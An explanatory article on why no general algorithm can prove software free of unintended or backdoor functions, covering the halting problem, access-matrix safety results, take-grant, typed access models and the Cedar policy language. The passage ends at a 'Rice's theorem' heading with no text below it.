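# Why no general check can show that a program has no unintended functions, and what this limits in auditing software and AI systems

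## What an unintended function is, and what "undecidable" means

A program's specification states what the program may do. An unintended function is anything the program does, on at least one input, that the specification does not allow. Some unintended functions are mistakes, and others are deliberate additions by a programmer, a supplier or an intruder. Auditors look for them in software that controls aircraft or chemical plants, and people who evaluate AI systems look for something similar in trained models.

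Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer, sets a limit to this search. No algorithm can correctly report, for every program, whether it has an unintended function. A related theorem covers permission systems: no algorithm can tell, in every case, whether an access right can end up with someone who should not have it. Neither theorem rules out checking a particular program, and many programs are easy to check. Exactly what the theorems rule out depends on the meaning of a few words, especially "unintended" and "undecidable".

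### A debug mode behind one number

Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist at the University of Bielefeld, describes an example in *Example of a Safety-Critical Element With Deliberately Unreliable Function* (2015). He heard of the case from Rainer Faller, who had encountered such software in his work. The software ran on a 32-bit processor and had a critical job. Its developers had built in a "Debug/Maintenance" mode in which various safety functions did not work and the software could respond to normal inputs in ways that were dangerous for the whole system. The documentation did not mention the mode. The only way to enter it was to give the software one particular string of 32 zeros and ones, out of about four billion possible strings.

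The number only switches the mode, and the danger comes from the ordinary inputs that follow. So "input" has to mean the whole sequence the program receives. A tester who restarts the software after trying each number could enter the mode and see nothing wrong.

A hidden function is an unintended function that ordinary use does not reveal, and a trigger is the input or condition that sets it off. A backdoor is a hidden function that someone planted and can set off with a trigger. This definition does not require malice, so the debug mode qualifies even if its developers only wanted to make maintenance easier. MITRE's *Hidden Functionality*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, similarly covers functions that are undocumented, outside the specification, and not accessible through any obvious command. The longer version of the entry, GCVE's *Hidden Functionality*, puts deliberately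 malicious code in the same category as hard-coded support accounts and "Easter eggs", the games and jokes that programmers hide in products.

### Unintended according to what?

Suppose the manual for Faller's software had described the maintenance mode, and the specification had allowed the mode whenever the plant was shut down. The program would be the same, but entering the mode during a shutdown would no longer be an unintended function.

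Ladkin gives a historical example of this. Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail at Berkeley, included a debugging option that a developer could turn on when compiling it. The option gave privileged access from a remote machine, which was convenient for working on Sendmail away from the office. Allman never meant working installations to have it, but some commercial Unix vendors shipped machines with it turned on. In 1988 the Morris worm, which brought down much of the early internet for days, spread partly through this option. The same code was a feature in Allman's own copy and a security hole on a customer's machine.

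Listing bad behaviours in general terms does not get round this. In *Reverse Engineering for the Detection of Undesirable Functionality in Commercial Software*, the company Wisdom Software lists three kinds: the program sends data to someone who should not get it, takes data or commands from someone who should not give them, or alters data destructively. Each definition relies on "should not" or an equivalent. Sending all of a user's files to a distant server is acceptable in a backup program but not in a calculator. The company acknowledges that wanted functions do these things too, and that only the context distinguishes them from unwanted ones.

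Whether a program has an unintended function depends on its specification. Let P(x) be what program P does on input x, where running forever counts as a behaviour, and let S(x) be the set of behaviours the specification allows on x. P has an unintended function if P(x) is not in S(x) for at least one x.

Unlike S, real specifications have gaps. They leave some behaviour neither allowed nor forbidden, so the auditor has to pick a convention. If anything unmentioned is allowed, an undocumented mode is acceptable unless someone thought to prohibit it. If anything unmentioned is forbidden, almost every program violates its specification, since hardly any specification settles every log entry and every millisecond of timing. Even Ladkin has to assume that the debug mode leads to a breach of the safety requirements. He notes that this needs assuming because a safety function can fail without the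 requirements being breached.

Aviation engineers have a workable compromise, which is to tolerate extra behaviour if it is harmless. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway (2019) explains three properties that a working group, which grew out of a 2015 US Federal Aviation Administration workshop, considers sufficient for approving a product. "Intent" means that the written record of the intended behaviour correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders want. "Correctness" means that the product matches the record under foreseeable operating conditions. "Innocuity" means that any part of the product that the record does not require must have no unacceptable impact, which in practice means no impact that compromises the safety assessment.

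Innocuity can hold even when Intent and Correctness are in doubt. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, mention a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because they could not be sure that the data were representative, but they did establish Innocuity, so they knew that the component would do no harm.

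The definition of an unintended function also leaves out one way a program can fail to match intent. If the written specification permits something the customer would have hated, a program that does it still complies. The fault is in the specification, so comparing the program with the specification cannot find it.

### Crashes, weird machines and untried abilities

A crash is the easiest fault to notice, because a tester can see that a program has stopped without consulting a specification. But a crash is an unintended function only if the specification rules it out. A controller that shuts itself down on corrupt data may be doing what its designers wanted. The absence of crashes is also weak evidence that a program has no unintended functions, since software in the debug mode can keep taking inputs and responding to them.

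With some vulnerabilities, the attacker supplies the unintended behaviour. Thomas Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a formal account of this. It starts from the machine the programmer meant to build, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and treats the actual program as an attempt to imitate that machine on a general-purpose computer. Some of the computer's states correspond to states of the intended machine, and some are harmless intermediate steps between them. The rest are "weird states", which the computer can enter because of a programming error, a hardware fault or a corrupted copy of the program. The program's instructions then keep running on data they were never meant for, and each further input acts as an instruction to an accidental new computer, called the weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that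 breaks a security property of the intended one. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets and should release a secret only for the right password. If the server keeps the pairs in linked lists, an attacker who can flip one bit of memory outside the processor's registers can then get someone else's secret by sending the right inputs. Dullien proves that the same attacker gains no significant advantage if the server keeps the pairs in a plain array.

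Nobody wrote a routine to reveal the secret into either version of that server. If inputs alone can steer a program this way, it has an unintended function by the definition above, but an auditor won't find any lines of code that contain it. By contrast, the dangerous behaviour of Faller's software was in the program text from the start, and the trigger only activated it.

An ability that nobody has looked for is not necessarily an unintended function. If an image editor can produce a convincing forged invoice, that is not an unintended function, even if its makers never thought of invoices, because its specification allows editing images. AI evaluators constantly encounter such unexamined abilities, since some may appear only after someone has worked on a model's prompts, tools and training, a process called elicitation. An ability found this way is an unintended function only if a specification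 does not allow it.

### Algorithms and the halting problem

From here on, grant the auditor a complete and exact specification. The undecidability theorems hold anyway.

Holloway imagines a perfect oracle called Quinn, who is always right about whether a statement is true. If Quinn vouches for some landing software, the regulator can approve it without knowing how it works. Holloway notes that Quinn doesn't exist, and in a footnote he leaves open whether certainty about such products will ever be possible. Computability theory addresses one version of that question, which is whether anyone could build a machine that judges statements about programs as reliably as Quinn.

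A mechanical procedure, or algorithm, is a finite list of exact steps that a clerk could follow without judgement or luck. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined this idea mathematically. His machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many conditions. A fixed table lists, for each condition and symbol, what to write or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which condition comes next. Turing argued that the machine can do whatever a human clerk can do with pencil and paper, because the clerk too can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. He also showed how to write any machine's table as a string of symbols, and described a single universal machine that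 reads such a string and imitates the machine it describes. Programs can therefore be inputs to other programs, as happens whenever a compiler runs.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if one algorithm halts with the right answer in every case. Otherwise it is undecidable. The question of whether one particular program halts on one particular input is decidable. Either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. A question is undecidable only when it covers infinitely many cases and no single algorithm answers them all correctly.

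The standard undecidable question, called the halting problem, is whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program H decides it. H always stops, and for any program p and input x it answers "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs forever on x. We can then write another program, Q, that uses H. Given the text of a program p, Q runs H on the pair (p, p) to find out whether p would halt with its own text as input. If H answers "yes", Q loops forever. If H answers "no", Q stops. Q can also be given its own text as input. If Q halts on it, then H, being always right, must have answered "yes", but in that case Q loops forever. If Q does not halt, H must have answered "no", but in that case Q stops. Both cases are impossible. The only assumption behind Q was that H exists, so there is no such H.

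This argument follows Hamkins and Nenu's presentation in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024). Strachey (1965) gave it in a few lines of code in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. He wrote that he had never seen a proof in print and had forgotten the one Turing once gave him in conversation. But Hamkins and Nenu find the self-referential argument in a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the phrase "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Turing's paper contains neither. His machines were meant to run forever, and he proved that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu show that this problem is equivalent to the halting problem, and they think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit for proving the halting problem undecidable. Turing's version is arguably better for auditors, since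 "will this program ever do that?" is close to what they want to know.

The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so it applies whether H is a page of code or an enormous neural network, as long as a computer runs it. For each candidate H, the proof produces only one program on which that H fails, which is less than people sometimes take it to show. Another checker may well get that program right, but it will fail on some other program.

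### Half an answer, and how impossibility spreads

Halting is semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The algorithm runs the program and waits for it to stop. If the program is still running after a week, it might stop later or it might never stop. No algorithm can confirm every "no". If one existed, a computer could run it alongside the waiting algorithm, alternating one step of each. One of the two would always finish, so the halting problem would be decidable, which contradicts the proof that it is undecidable.

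This undermines another claim in *Reverse Engineering for the Detection of Undesirable Functionality in Commercial Software*, that reverse engineering can determine exactly what functions any software has. Wisdom Software's method is to describe the smallest pieces of code and combine those descriptions into descriptions of larger pieces. This is sensible and can work completely for code without loops. For loops whose length depends on the data, the analyst chooses a fixed number of rounds. An analyst who chooses 1,000 will miss harmful behavior that first occurs in round 1,001. A higher number would help with that loop, but because the halting problem is undecidable, no general rule for choosing the number is always right.

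A reduction mechanically translates one problem into another, so that solving the second would solve the first. If the first is undecidable, the second must be too. Hamkins and Nenu give an example based on Davis's question about the halting of one fixed machine at a time. Suppose the fixed machine is a universal one, U, which can run any program. Program e halts on input x exactly when U halts on a single input that combines e and x. An algorithm that predicted whether U halts on every input would therefore decide halting for all programs, which is impossible. So restricting an audit to one product doesn't necessarily avoid this limit. If the product runs other people's programs, as a web browser does, predicting whether it halts on each input is as hard as the general problem.

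To show that a new question is undecidable, one translates the halting problem into that question. Translating the new question into the halting problem shows only that it is no harder than halting. The proof about access rights starts from halting, and so does the proof of Rice's theorem, which shows that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program computes rather than how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

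### Two useless checkers

Since no check is perfect, it helps to have words for the two ways of being imperfect. Call a check sound if it never passes a program that has the unintended function, and complete if it never refuses a program that is free of it. (Some writers on bug-finding tools use the words the other way round.)

It is easy to make a checker that is only sound or only complete. A checker that rejects every program is sound because it never passes a bad one, and a checker that passes every program is complete because it never rejects a good one. Both run instantly, but neither is useful. A vendor's claim that a tool "never misses a backdoor" is therefore uninformative unless the vendor also says how many clean programs the tool rejects. The theorems rule out a check that is sound, complete and always finishes, since such a check would decide the question.

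Useful checkers fall in between. According to a note hosted by the University of Illinois, it is possible to build a checker that is right about some programs and answers "too complicated" for the rest. If the auditor treats "too complicated" as a refusal, the check is sound and incomplete, and its usefulness depends on how often it gives that answer for programs that people actually write.

### No algorithm, no time, no information

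People say "we can't check that" for quite different reasons, and undecidability often gets the blame for the other two.

A question about programs with no memory limit is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for all of them, however fast the computer is and however long the auditor waits. An auditor can still use a checker that covers a narrower class of programs, sometimes gives wrong answers, or sometimes answers "too complicated".

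People sometimes object that the halting theorem is irrelevant to real computers because their memory is limited. The objection is partly right, since any real software is, as Dullien observes, a finite-state machine, though a very large one. Without new input, a deterministic machine with finitely many states must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such machines, by running the program until it stops or a state recurs. But even the toy computer in Dullien's paper has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, a quarter of a megabyte, and the number of possible contents of that memory has more than 631,000 digits. An algorithm that may have to go through them all would take too long to be useful. Unlike the halting theorem, this obstacle can be overcome, because a cleverer method may exploit some structure in the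 program and skip nearly all of the states.

A checker can also fail because it lacks information. Suppose an assessor has only black-box access to two copies of Faller's software, one with the debug mode and one without. He can enter inputs and see outputs, but he can't see the code or internal states, as he could with white-box access. Until he enters the number that triggers the debug mode, both copies give the same outputs, so no amount of computing time or mathematical skill will let him tell them apart. This limit is separate from the halting theorem, which applies even to a checker like the imaginary H that has the complete text of every program.

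The problem in Faller's case seems to have been almost entirely a lack of information. An engineer with the source code would have had a fair chance of noticing a line that compares the input with one odd constant and then disables the safety functions. Ladkin proposes that the safety standard require developers to write such modes into the design specification and require assessors to take them into account.

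## Whether an access right can leak

Operating systems keep a record of who may do what to which file, and let users change it. The owner of a report can let a colleague read it, and under some rules the colleague can pass that permission on. Each step may be legitimate, yet the permission can end up with someone the owner wanted to keep out. The safety problem is to decide whether, given the rules and the current permissions, a particular right can ever reach someone who should not have it.

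Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every permission system, whether an access right can leak. This is true even though the permission systems in their model have no arithmetic or loops, and their rules cannot check that a permission is missing.

### The access matrix and its commands

In the model, subjects are the active parties, typically running programs, and objects are the things they act on, typically files. Every subject is also an object, because one program may hold rights over another. The model has a finite list of generic rights, such as read, write, execute and own, each of which can apply to any object. The access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object. The cell where row s meets column o lists the rights that s holds over o.

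Six primitive operations change the matrix: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject, and destroy an object. A new subject gets an empty row and an empty column, and a new object that is not a subject gets only an empty column.

Users can apply these operations only by running commands that the system's designer has written in advance. A command takes some subjects and objects as parameters, checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, and then carries out a fixed list of primitive operations. If any of the rights is missing, the command does nothing. The model doesn't specify which commands people will run or in what order, since users are unpredictable.

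Harrison and colleagues illustrate this with two programs, Sam and Joe. Anyone can run CREATE, which makes a new file and gives its creator the right "own". The owner of a file can run CONFER to give any subject the right to read, write or execute it, and REMOVE to take such a right back. No command hands over ownership. At the start Sam and Joe have no rights and there are no files. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and then lets Joe execute Code and read Data. These four commands produce the following matrix:

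| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | | | own | own |
| **Joe** | | | execute | read |

The model can express much more than this. Harrison and colleagues thought it covered almost all the protection schemes proposed by then, and they used it to model a version of Unix file permissions. Unix lets an owner open a file to everybody, which is hard to model because a command can change only a fixed number of cells and the number of users has no limit. They therefore treated the file as a subject and put the right "anyone can read" in the cell where the file's row meets its own column. The undecidability proof also stores information in these diagonal cells.

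### What counts as a leak

A command leaks a right r if it enters r into a cell that did not hold r immediately before. A starting matrix is unsafe for r if some sequence of commands leads to a leak of r, and safe otherwise.

By this definition, Sam leaked "read" when he deliberately let Joe read Data, and any system that lets people share files leaks rights constantly. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest a more modest requirement. Before Sam gives a right away, he should be able to find out whether it could then spread to people he has not authorised. To test this, he enters the new right into the matrix, then deletes himself and anyone else who could pass the right on but whom he trusts not to. If he leaves himself in, the answer will usually be "unsafe" merely because he could run CONFER again.

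In the example, deleting Sam leaves Data without an owner. A subject can become an owner only by creating a new file, so nobody can ever own Data again or give anyone else the right to read it. Sam's file is secure in this sense. But the matrix is still unsafe for "read", because Joe can create a file of his own and let somebody read it. By definition, a matrix is unsafe if the right can spread to any cell, but Sam only wants to know about one file.

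The model also tracks rights, not information. Joe can read Data, so he could copy its contents into his own file and show that file to anyone. This would leak the contents of Data without leaking the right to read it.

### A permission system that acts as a Turing machine

The proof reduces a form of the halting problem to the question of whether a right can leak. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine started on a blank tape, whether the machine will ever enter a particular final state. Harrison and colleagues translate each machine into a permission system that leaks a certain right if and only if the machine enters that state.

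The tape has a first cell and runs on forever to the right. Each cell that the machine has reached becomes a subject: s1 stands for cell 1, s2 for cell 2, and so on. The matrix doesn't order its subjects, so the access right "own" records the order of the cells, with s1 owning s2, s2 owning s3, and so on. Each tape symbol is also a right. If cell 3 holds the symbol Y, then s3 holds the right Y to itself. The machine's states are rights too, and the subject for the cell that the machine is reading holds the current state to itself. A final right, "end", marks the last subject in the chain. All these rights only record what the machine is doing and have nothing to do with files.

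Suppose the first four cells hold WXYZ, and the machine is in state q and reading cell 2. The matrix looks like this:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W | own | | |
| **s2** | | X, q | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

Now suppose the machine's table contains this instruction: in state q, reading X, write Y, move one cell left and go into state p. The permission system has a command for this instruction. The command takes two subjects and checks that one owns the other, and that the owned subject holds both q and X to itself. Here the two subjects must be s1 and s2. The command deletes q and X from s2's diagonal cell and enters Y there, and it enters p into s1's diagonal cell. Afterwards the matrix looks like this:

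| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W, p | own | | |
| **s2** | | Y | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

The tape now reads WYYZ, and the machine is in state p and reading cell 1, just as the instruction requires.

An instruction that moves right needs two commands. The first works like the command above, but in the other direction. The second applies when the machine steps past the last tape cell it has reached. It requires the right "end" in the current subject's diagonal cell, creates a new subject owned by the current one, and gives the new subject the blank symbol, the new state and the right "end". This lets the matrix grow whenever the machine needs more tape.

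The starting matrix has one subject, which holds the machine's initial state, the blank symbol and "end". A machine's table is finite, so a computer can write out all the commands.

Users may run commands in any order, but they can only carry out the machine's next move or do nothing, so the final state can't get into the matrix unless the machine reaches it. The matrix always contains exactly one state, and each diagonal cell contains exactly one symbol. The machine has at most one move for that state and symbol. If the move is to the right, the subject either owns a next subject or carries the "end" mark, never both, so only one of the two commands for that move is available.

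Let f be the machine's final state. If the machine reaches f, the matching commands enter the right f into a cell that did not hold it, which is a leak. If the machine never reaches f, no available command ever enters f, so the system is safe for f. An algorithm that decided safety for all permission systems would therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a small gap in this argument. If a machine's initial state is already f, f is in the matrix from the beginning and never leaks. Checking for this case first closes the gap, because such a machine is already in its final state.

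Whether a leak exists is still semi-decidable, since an algorithm can try every command, then every sequence of two commands, then of three, and so on, and will eventually find a leak if there is one.

### One fixed system, and systems that cannot grow

As with halting, restricting the question to one fixed system doesn't always make it decidable. Harrison and colleagues apply the translation to a universal Turing machine, which gives one fixed list of commands. The starting matrix holds the program for the universal machine to run. No algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix of this system.

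The proof assumes that the system can create subjects without limit. Every real system has a bounded number of subjects and objects, so its safety is decidable, just as halting is decidable for a machine with limited memory.

Harrison and colleagues prove that even without creation commands, the problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and every other problem that can be solved within such a limit can be translated into it efficiently. No known algorithm solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

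### What the theorem leaves open

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not discourage people working on the verification of operating systems, who would only have to consider restricted or individual cases and had "undoubtedly" realised this already. The theorem does not rule out a proof that a particular matrix in a particular system is safe, or an algorithm that decides whether any given matrix is safe in some useful system, or even in a whole class of systems.

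They compare the situation with grammars for programming languages. A grammar is a set of rules for building valid programs, and it is ambiguous if the rules allow two readings of the same program. No algorithm can tell whether any given context-free grammar, the usual kind, is ambiguous. This has not been much of an obstacle for language designers, because most programming languages have grammars that pass a test called LR(k). A grammar that passes is unambiguous, but one that fails could be either. In the terms used for program checkers, the test is sound but incomplete.

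Permission systems had no equivalent in 1976. Harrison and colleagues wanted a class of systems that was easy to check and included most of the systems people would seriously consider building, but they thought finding one would be very difficult. They found a class that an algorithm could check, though they said it was not realistic.

### One operation per command

The systems in this class are "mono-operational": each command performs only one primitive operation. Harrison and colleagues argued that a checker for such systems only needs to examine short sequences of commands. They reasoned that the shortest sequence that ends in a leak needs no deletions, because no command requires a right to be absent. It also needs at most one creation. A command with one operation can't create a subject and also give it rights, so new subjects start out indistinguishable and one can replace all the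 others. The remaining commands each enter a right into a cell that lacked it. The sequence must end when the cells are full, so the checker can try all sequences up to a fixed length.

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li discovered that the step about deletions is wrong. Their counterexample has one subject, which holds a right r to itself, and two commands, one that deletes r from that cell and one that enters it. Running the deletion and then the entry puts r into a cell that did not hold it immediately before, so r leaks by the 1976 definition. The 1976 procedure never runs the deletion, so it would report the system as safe. Several textbooks had reprinted the faulty proof.

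The result itself survives. The corrected proof by Tripunitara and Li allows for the deletion of r from the cell where the leak will happen, and for the destruction and re-creation of the subject or object involved. If a system starts with g rights, S subjects and O objects (counting subjects as objects), the largest of their bounds on the shortest leaking sequence is

g(S + 1)(O + 2) + g(2S + O + 2) + 4.

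For a matrix with 5 rights, 10 subjects and 20 objects, this comes to 1,424 commands. There are an enormous number of possible sequences of that length, and a checker may have trouble finding one that leaks. Harrison and colleagues prove that the search is hard by using a problem about acquaintances. In their proof, the matrix records who knows whom, and the only command takes k people, checks that they all know one another, and then enters a new right somewhere. The right can leak exactly when such a group of k people exists. Finding one is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody has a method that is fast in every case.

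An auditor who finds a leak in a mono-operational system can prove it by listing the commands that cause it, and anyone can check the list quickly. But Harrison and colleagues thought that probably no proof method guarantees a similarly short proof for every safe system.

The restriction is also too severe to be useful. Even Sam's CREATE command violates it, since it makes a file and then enters "own". Sandhu (1992) points out in *The Typed Access Matrix Model* that nothing in a mono-operational system connects a new subject or object to its creator, so creating them is essentially useless.

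### Leaks that are only temporary, and leaks to one file

The mistake about deletions comes from the word "before". Under the formal definition, a right leaks if it enters a cell that did not hold it one operation earlier. Tripunitara and Li argue that Harrison and colleagues probably meant a cell that did not hold it in the starting matrix. They call this version "simple-safety". A system violates it only if the right appears in a cell that did not hold it at the start and is still there when the command finishes. A subject that loses a right and gets it back does not violate simple-safety, and under this definition the 1976 proof about mono-operational systems is correct. Most later research used simple-safety, often without noticing the difference. Simple-safety is also undecidable, because the Turing-machine proof works for either definition.

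The two definitions differ on rights that exist only for a moment. Harrison and colleagues describe an "indirect read" command that enters the right to read a file in the matrix and deletes it before finishing. They count this as a leak, since in a real system the data would move while the right was present. Tripunitara and Li object that this would let users exercise rights in the middle of a command, even one that then fails, and they know of no system that works this way. They seem right about real systems. But somebody does see the data in an indirect read, so an analyst who adopts simple-safety has to represent the read differently, for instance by leaving the right in the matrix.

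Tripunitara and Li also found a mistake in a method that Harrison and colleagues had suggested for turning Sam's question about one file into the general one. Sam would put a special marker in the diagonal cell for Data and add a command that grants another new right, as an alarm, whenever anyone holds "read" to the marked object. Harrison and colleagues claimed that the alarm right could leak exactly when the right to read Data could.

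This fails for Sam because Data is a file, not a subject, so it has no row and no diagonal cell. If Sam treats Data as a subject, the alarm can go off at once because Joe can already read the file, even though nothing new has leaked. Tripunitara and Li list three further flaws. The object may not exist yet, like a configuration file that a browser creates when it first runs. Someone may destroy the object and re-create it under the same name, which removes the marker. And a command may enter the right and delete it before the alarm command can run.

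Even a flawless version would not have proved the question about one file undecidable, because the translation goes in the wrong direction. Tripunitara and Li give a translation in the other direction. They determine whether a right can leak anywhere by asking whether it can leak to each existing object, and then to one object that does not exist yet. One new object is enough because all unused names are interchangeable. An algorithm for the question about one object would therefore answer the general question, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm can exist. For simple-safety, they extend this to the question of whether a particular subject can get a particular right to a particular object.

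### Take and grant

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that attackers often broke into supposedly secure systems within hours. They thought one reason was that simple permission rules can interact in very complex ways. Their "take-grant" model has a small fixed set of rules instead of letting designers write arbitrary commands.

The model is a network of subjects and objects, with arrows showing which rights each one holds over others. If Joe has the right "take" over Sam, he can acquire any right that Sam holds. If Joe has the right "grant" over Sam, he can give Sam any right that he himself holds. Subjects can also give up rights, and they can create new objects and choose which rights they hold over them.

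If both sides cooperate, "take" can pass rights in either direction. Suppose Joe has "take" over Sam, and Sam wants to read a file that only Joe can read. Sam creates a new object, a drop box, with "take" and "grant" over it. Joe takes from Sam the right to grant things to the drop box, then grants the drop box the right to read the file. Sam takes that right from the drop box. A similar trick works for "grant".

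This symmetry makes checking easy. In the simple case where everything in the network is a subject that may cooperate, rights can travel in both directions along any chain of take and grant arrows, but never between parts of the network that no such chain connects. To find out whether Sam can get a right to some file, a checker follows these arrows from Sam and looks for anyone who already holds that right. The general model also has passive objects such as files, which complicate the condition. The checking time still grows only in proportion to the size of the network, even though subjects can create as many new objects as they like.

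Sandhu notes that take-grant systems fall outside the decidable classes previously known in the 1976 model, since their rules test two rights at once and can perform several operations. Whether a right can leak is decidable in take-grant systems because of what their particular rules do, and small changes to those rules can make the system behave very differently.

The drawback is that users have little control over sharing. A user who has "grant" over a colleague can pass on every right he holds. A designer can't set the kind of rule most organisations need, such as one that lets the user share permission to read but not permission to write.

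### Systems without deletion, and systems with types

In the Turing-machine proof, commands delete the old state and symbol at every step. Systems that ban deletion and destruction are called monotonic. Sandhu reports that this ban makes safety decidable only if each command also checks for no more than one right. If commands can check for two, safety is undecidable even in monotonic systems, and most practical policies need at least two checks.

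Real users must be able to revoke permissions, which a monotonic system does not allow, but an analyst can often ignore revocation and treat the system as monotonic. If Sam can take back Joe's permission and then give it to him again, the worst case is the same as if Sam had never taken it back. Ignoring deletions does not hide a violation of simple-safety, because commands never require a right to be absent, but it can cause false alarms. Sandhu's example is a command that transfers a right, giving it to one subject and deleting it from another. If the analyst ignores the deletion, both subjects appear to hold a right that only one of them can hold. The same problem arises with a right that its holder can use only a fixed number of times.

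Sandhu's solution is to add types. Every subject and object gets a type when it is created, such as "user", "security officer" or "file", and the type never changes. Each creation command has parent types, which are the types of the subjects and objects that must already exist, and child types, which are the types of those it creates. These commands form a graph with an arrow from each parent type to each child type. If the system is monotonic and no path along the arrows leads back to the type where it started, safety is decidable.

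The algorithm first creates every object that could affect the answer. It orders the creation commands so that parents come before children, and applies each command once to every possible combination of parents. In one of Sandhu's examples, with more familiar names, a manager can create projects, and a manager and a project can together create a report. The system starts with one manager and one project. The algorithm creates one more project and then a report for each of the two projects, which makes five objects. The algorithm then runs the remaining commands until the matrix stops changing, and reads the answer from the relevant cell.

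In the real system the manager might create a thousand projects, but the analysis needs only one representative because they all have the same ancestry and start with the same rights. If any of the thousand could acquire some right, the representative could acquire the corresponding right too. Since nothing is ever deleted or required to be absent, the representative can collect all the rights that the thousand could have between them.

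The Turing-machine construction does not satisfy Sandhu's condition. Each new tape cell comes from a cell of the same type, so there is an arrow from that type to itself. The construction needs this loop to keep extending the tape. Sandhu says that some such loops are harmless and that practical policies don't need the others.

His main example is a policy that ordinary file permissions handle badly. Tom writes a document and lets Dick read it, but wants to make sure that Dick can't pass the contents to Harry. Joe posed the same problem when he could copy Data into his own file. Dick is trustworthy, but a program running on his behalf might contain a Trojan horse that secretly copies the document. In Sandhu's scheme, Dick can't read the document with ordinary programs and has to create a "confined" subject, which can read it but can never write to or create anything. The types in this policy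 have no cycles. The policy includes revocation, but the analysis can ignore it because anything revoked can be granted again.

Safety in these acyclic systems is decidable but NP-hard, partly because the algorithm may have to create an exponential number of objects. Sandhu therefore proposes a version in which commands have at most three parameters. It can express the same policies, and its decidable cases can be checked in polynomial time. He considers these cases adequate for practical monotonic policies. In *Safety Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix Model*, Soshi (2000) later let types change over time to cover systems that are not monotonic.

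Safety can be decidable even when users choose who may use their files, an arrangement known as discretionary access control. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara give an algorithm that decides safety for a well-known scheme of this kind, the Graham-Denning scheme, in time that grows with the cube of the input size. They call it a myth that safety is undecidable in discretionary access control, a conclusion some people had drawn from the 1976 theorem. The undecidable cases come from letting a designer write arbitrary commands, and owners can share their files without such commands.

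### Cedar, a policy language designed for analysis

Cedar is an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what in an application, and Amazon Web Services uses it at scale. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues designed it so that a computer can analyse its policies precisely (*Cedar*, 2024). Each policy permits or forbids a kind of request. The system refuses any request that no policy permits, and a single matching "forbid" overrides every "permit".

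One example is TinyTodo, an application for sharing to-do lists. One policy lets every user create lists and see which lists they own. Another forbids interns to create lists. If a programmer tries to merge these into one policy, Cedar's tools build a logical formula that is true for any request that the old and new policies answer differently. They then give the formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. Here the solver finds that Aaron, an intern, could see which lists he owns under the old policies but not under the new one. The programmer had accidentally forbidden interns to see which lists they own as well as to create lists. Adding one condition fixes this. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), if the solver finds no such difference, the two sets of policies are guaranteed to be equivalent.

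The check is sound, complete and, in principle, always finishes. No check can have all three properties for programs in general, but this one can because Cedar's language is restricted. Cedar policies have no side effects or general loops. They can search only through sets and the hierarchy of users, groups and resources, and their string matching is basic. For analysis, they must also fit a schema, which lists the application's types of users and resources and the information attached to each.

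Cutler and colleagues use team hierarchies to show why these limits matter. In a sensible hierarchy, no team contains itself, so team A can't belong to team B while team B belongs to team A. Unless the solver is given this rule, it may report a problem that arises only in a hierarchy that breaks it. Stating the rule for every possible team would make the problem undecidable, and the solver might then run out of time or give no answer. Cedar's designers therefore state it only for the teams and other items that the policies mention. This is enough because a policy without general loops can refer to only a finite number of items, which the tools can list in advance.

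Translating and solving took about 75 milliseconds on average for three small sample applications. When the paper appeared, its authors had proved by hand that the method was sound and complete, and were still working on a proof that a computer could check. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's page about the language, *Cedar*, also describes its analysis as sound and complete.

This differs from the safety problem of 1976. The solver considers every arrangement of users, teams and lists that fits the schema, whether or not the application could produce it, rather than following a series of changes from a starting state. If it shows that no member of the interns' team can create a list, this remains true however the data changes, as long as the policies stay the same. But it can't determine whether Aaron will eventually be able to read a particular list. When Andrew shares his list with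 the interns, TinyTodo's own code updates the data, and Aaron can then read the list without any change in the policies. Cedar does not analyse that code, which is an ordinary program, so it can't show whether the code might ever add Aaron when nobody asked it to.

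## Why no procedure finds every hidden function

TinyTodo's own code, like most software, is in a general-purpose language, whose loops can run for any length of time. For programs in such languages, almost no question about what they do has a check that is sound, complete and certain to finish. Henry Gordon Rice proved this as a doctoral student at Syracuse University.

### Rice's theorem

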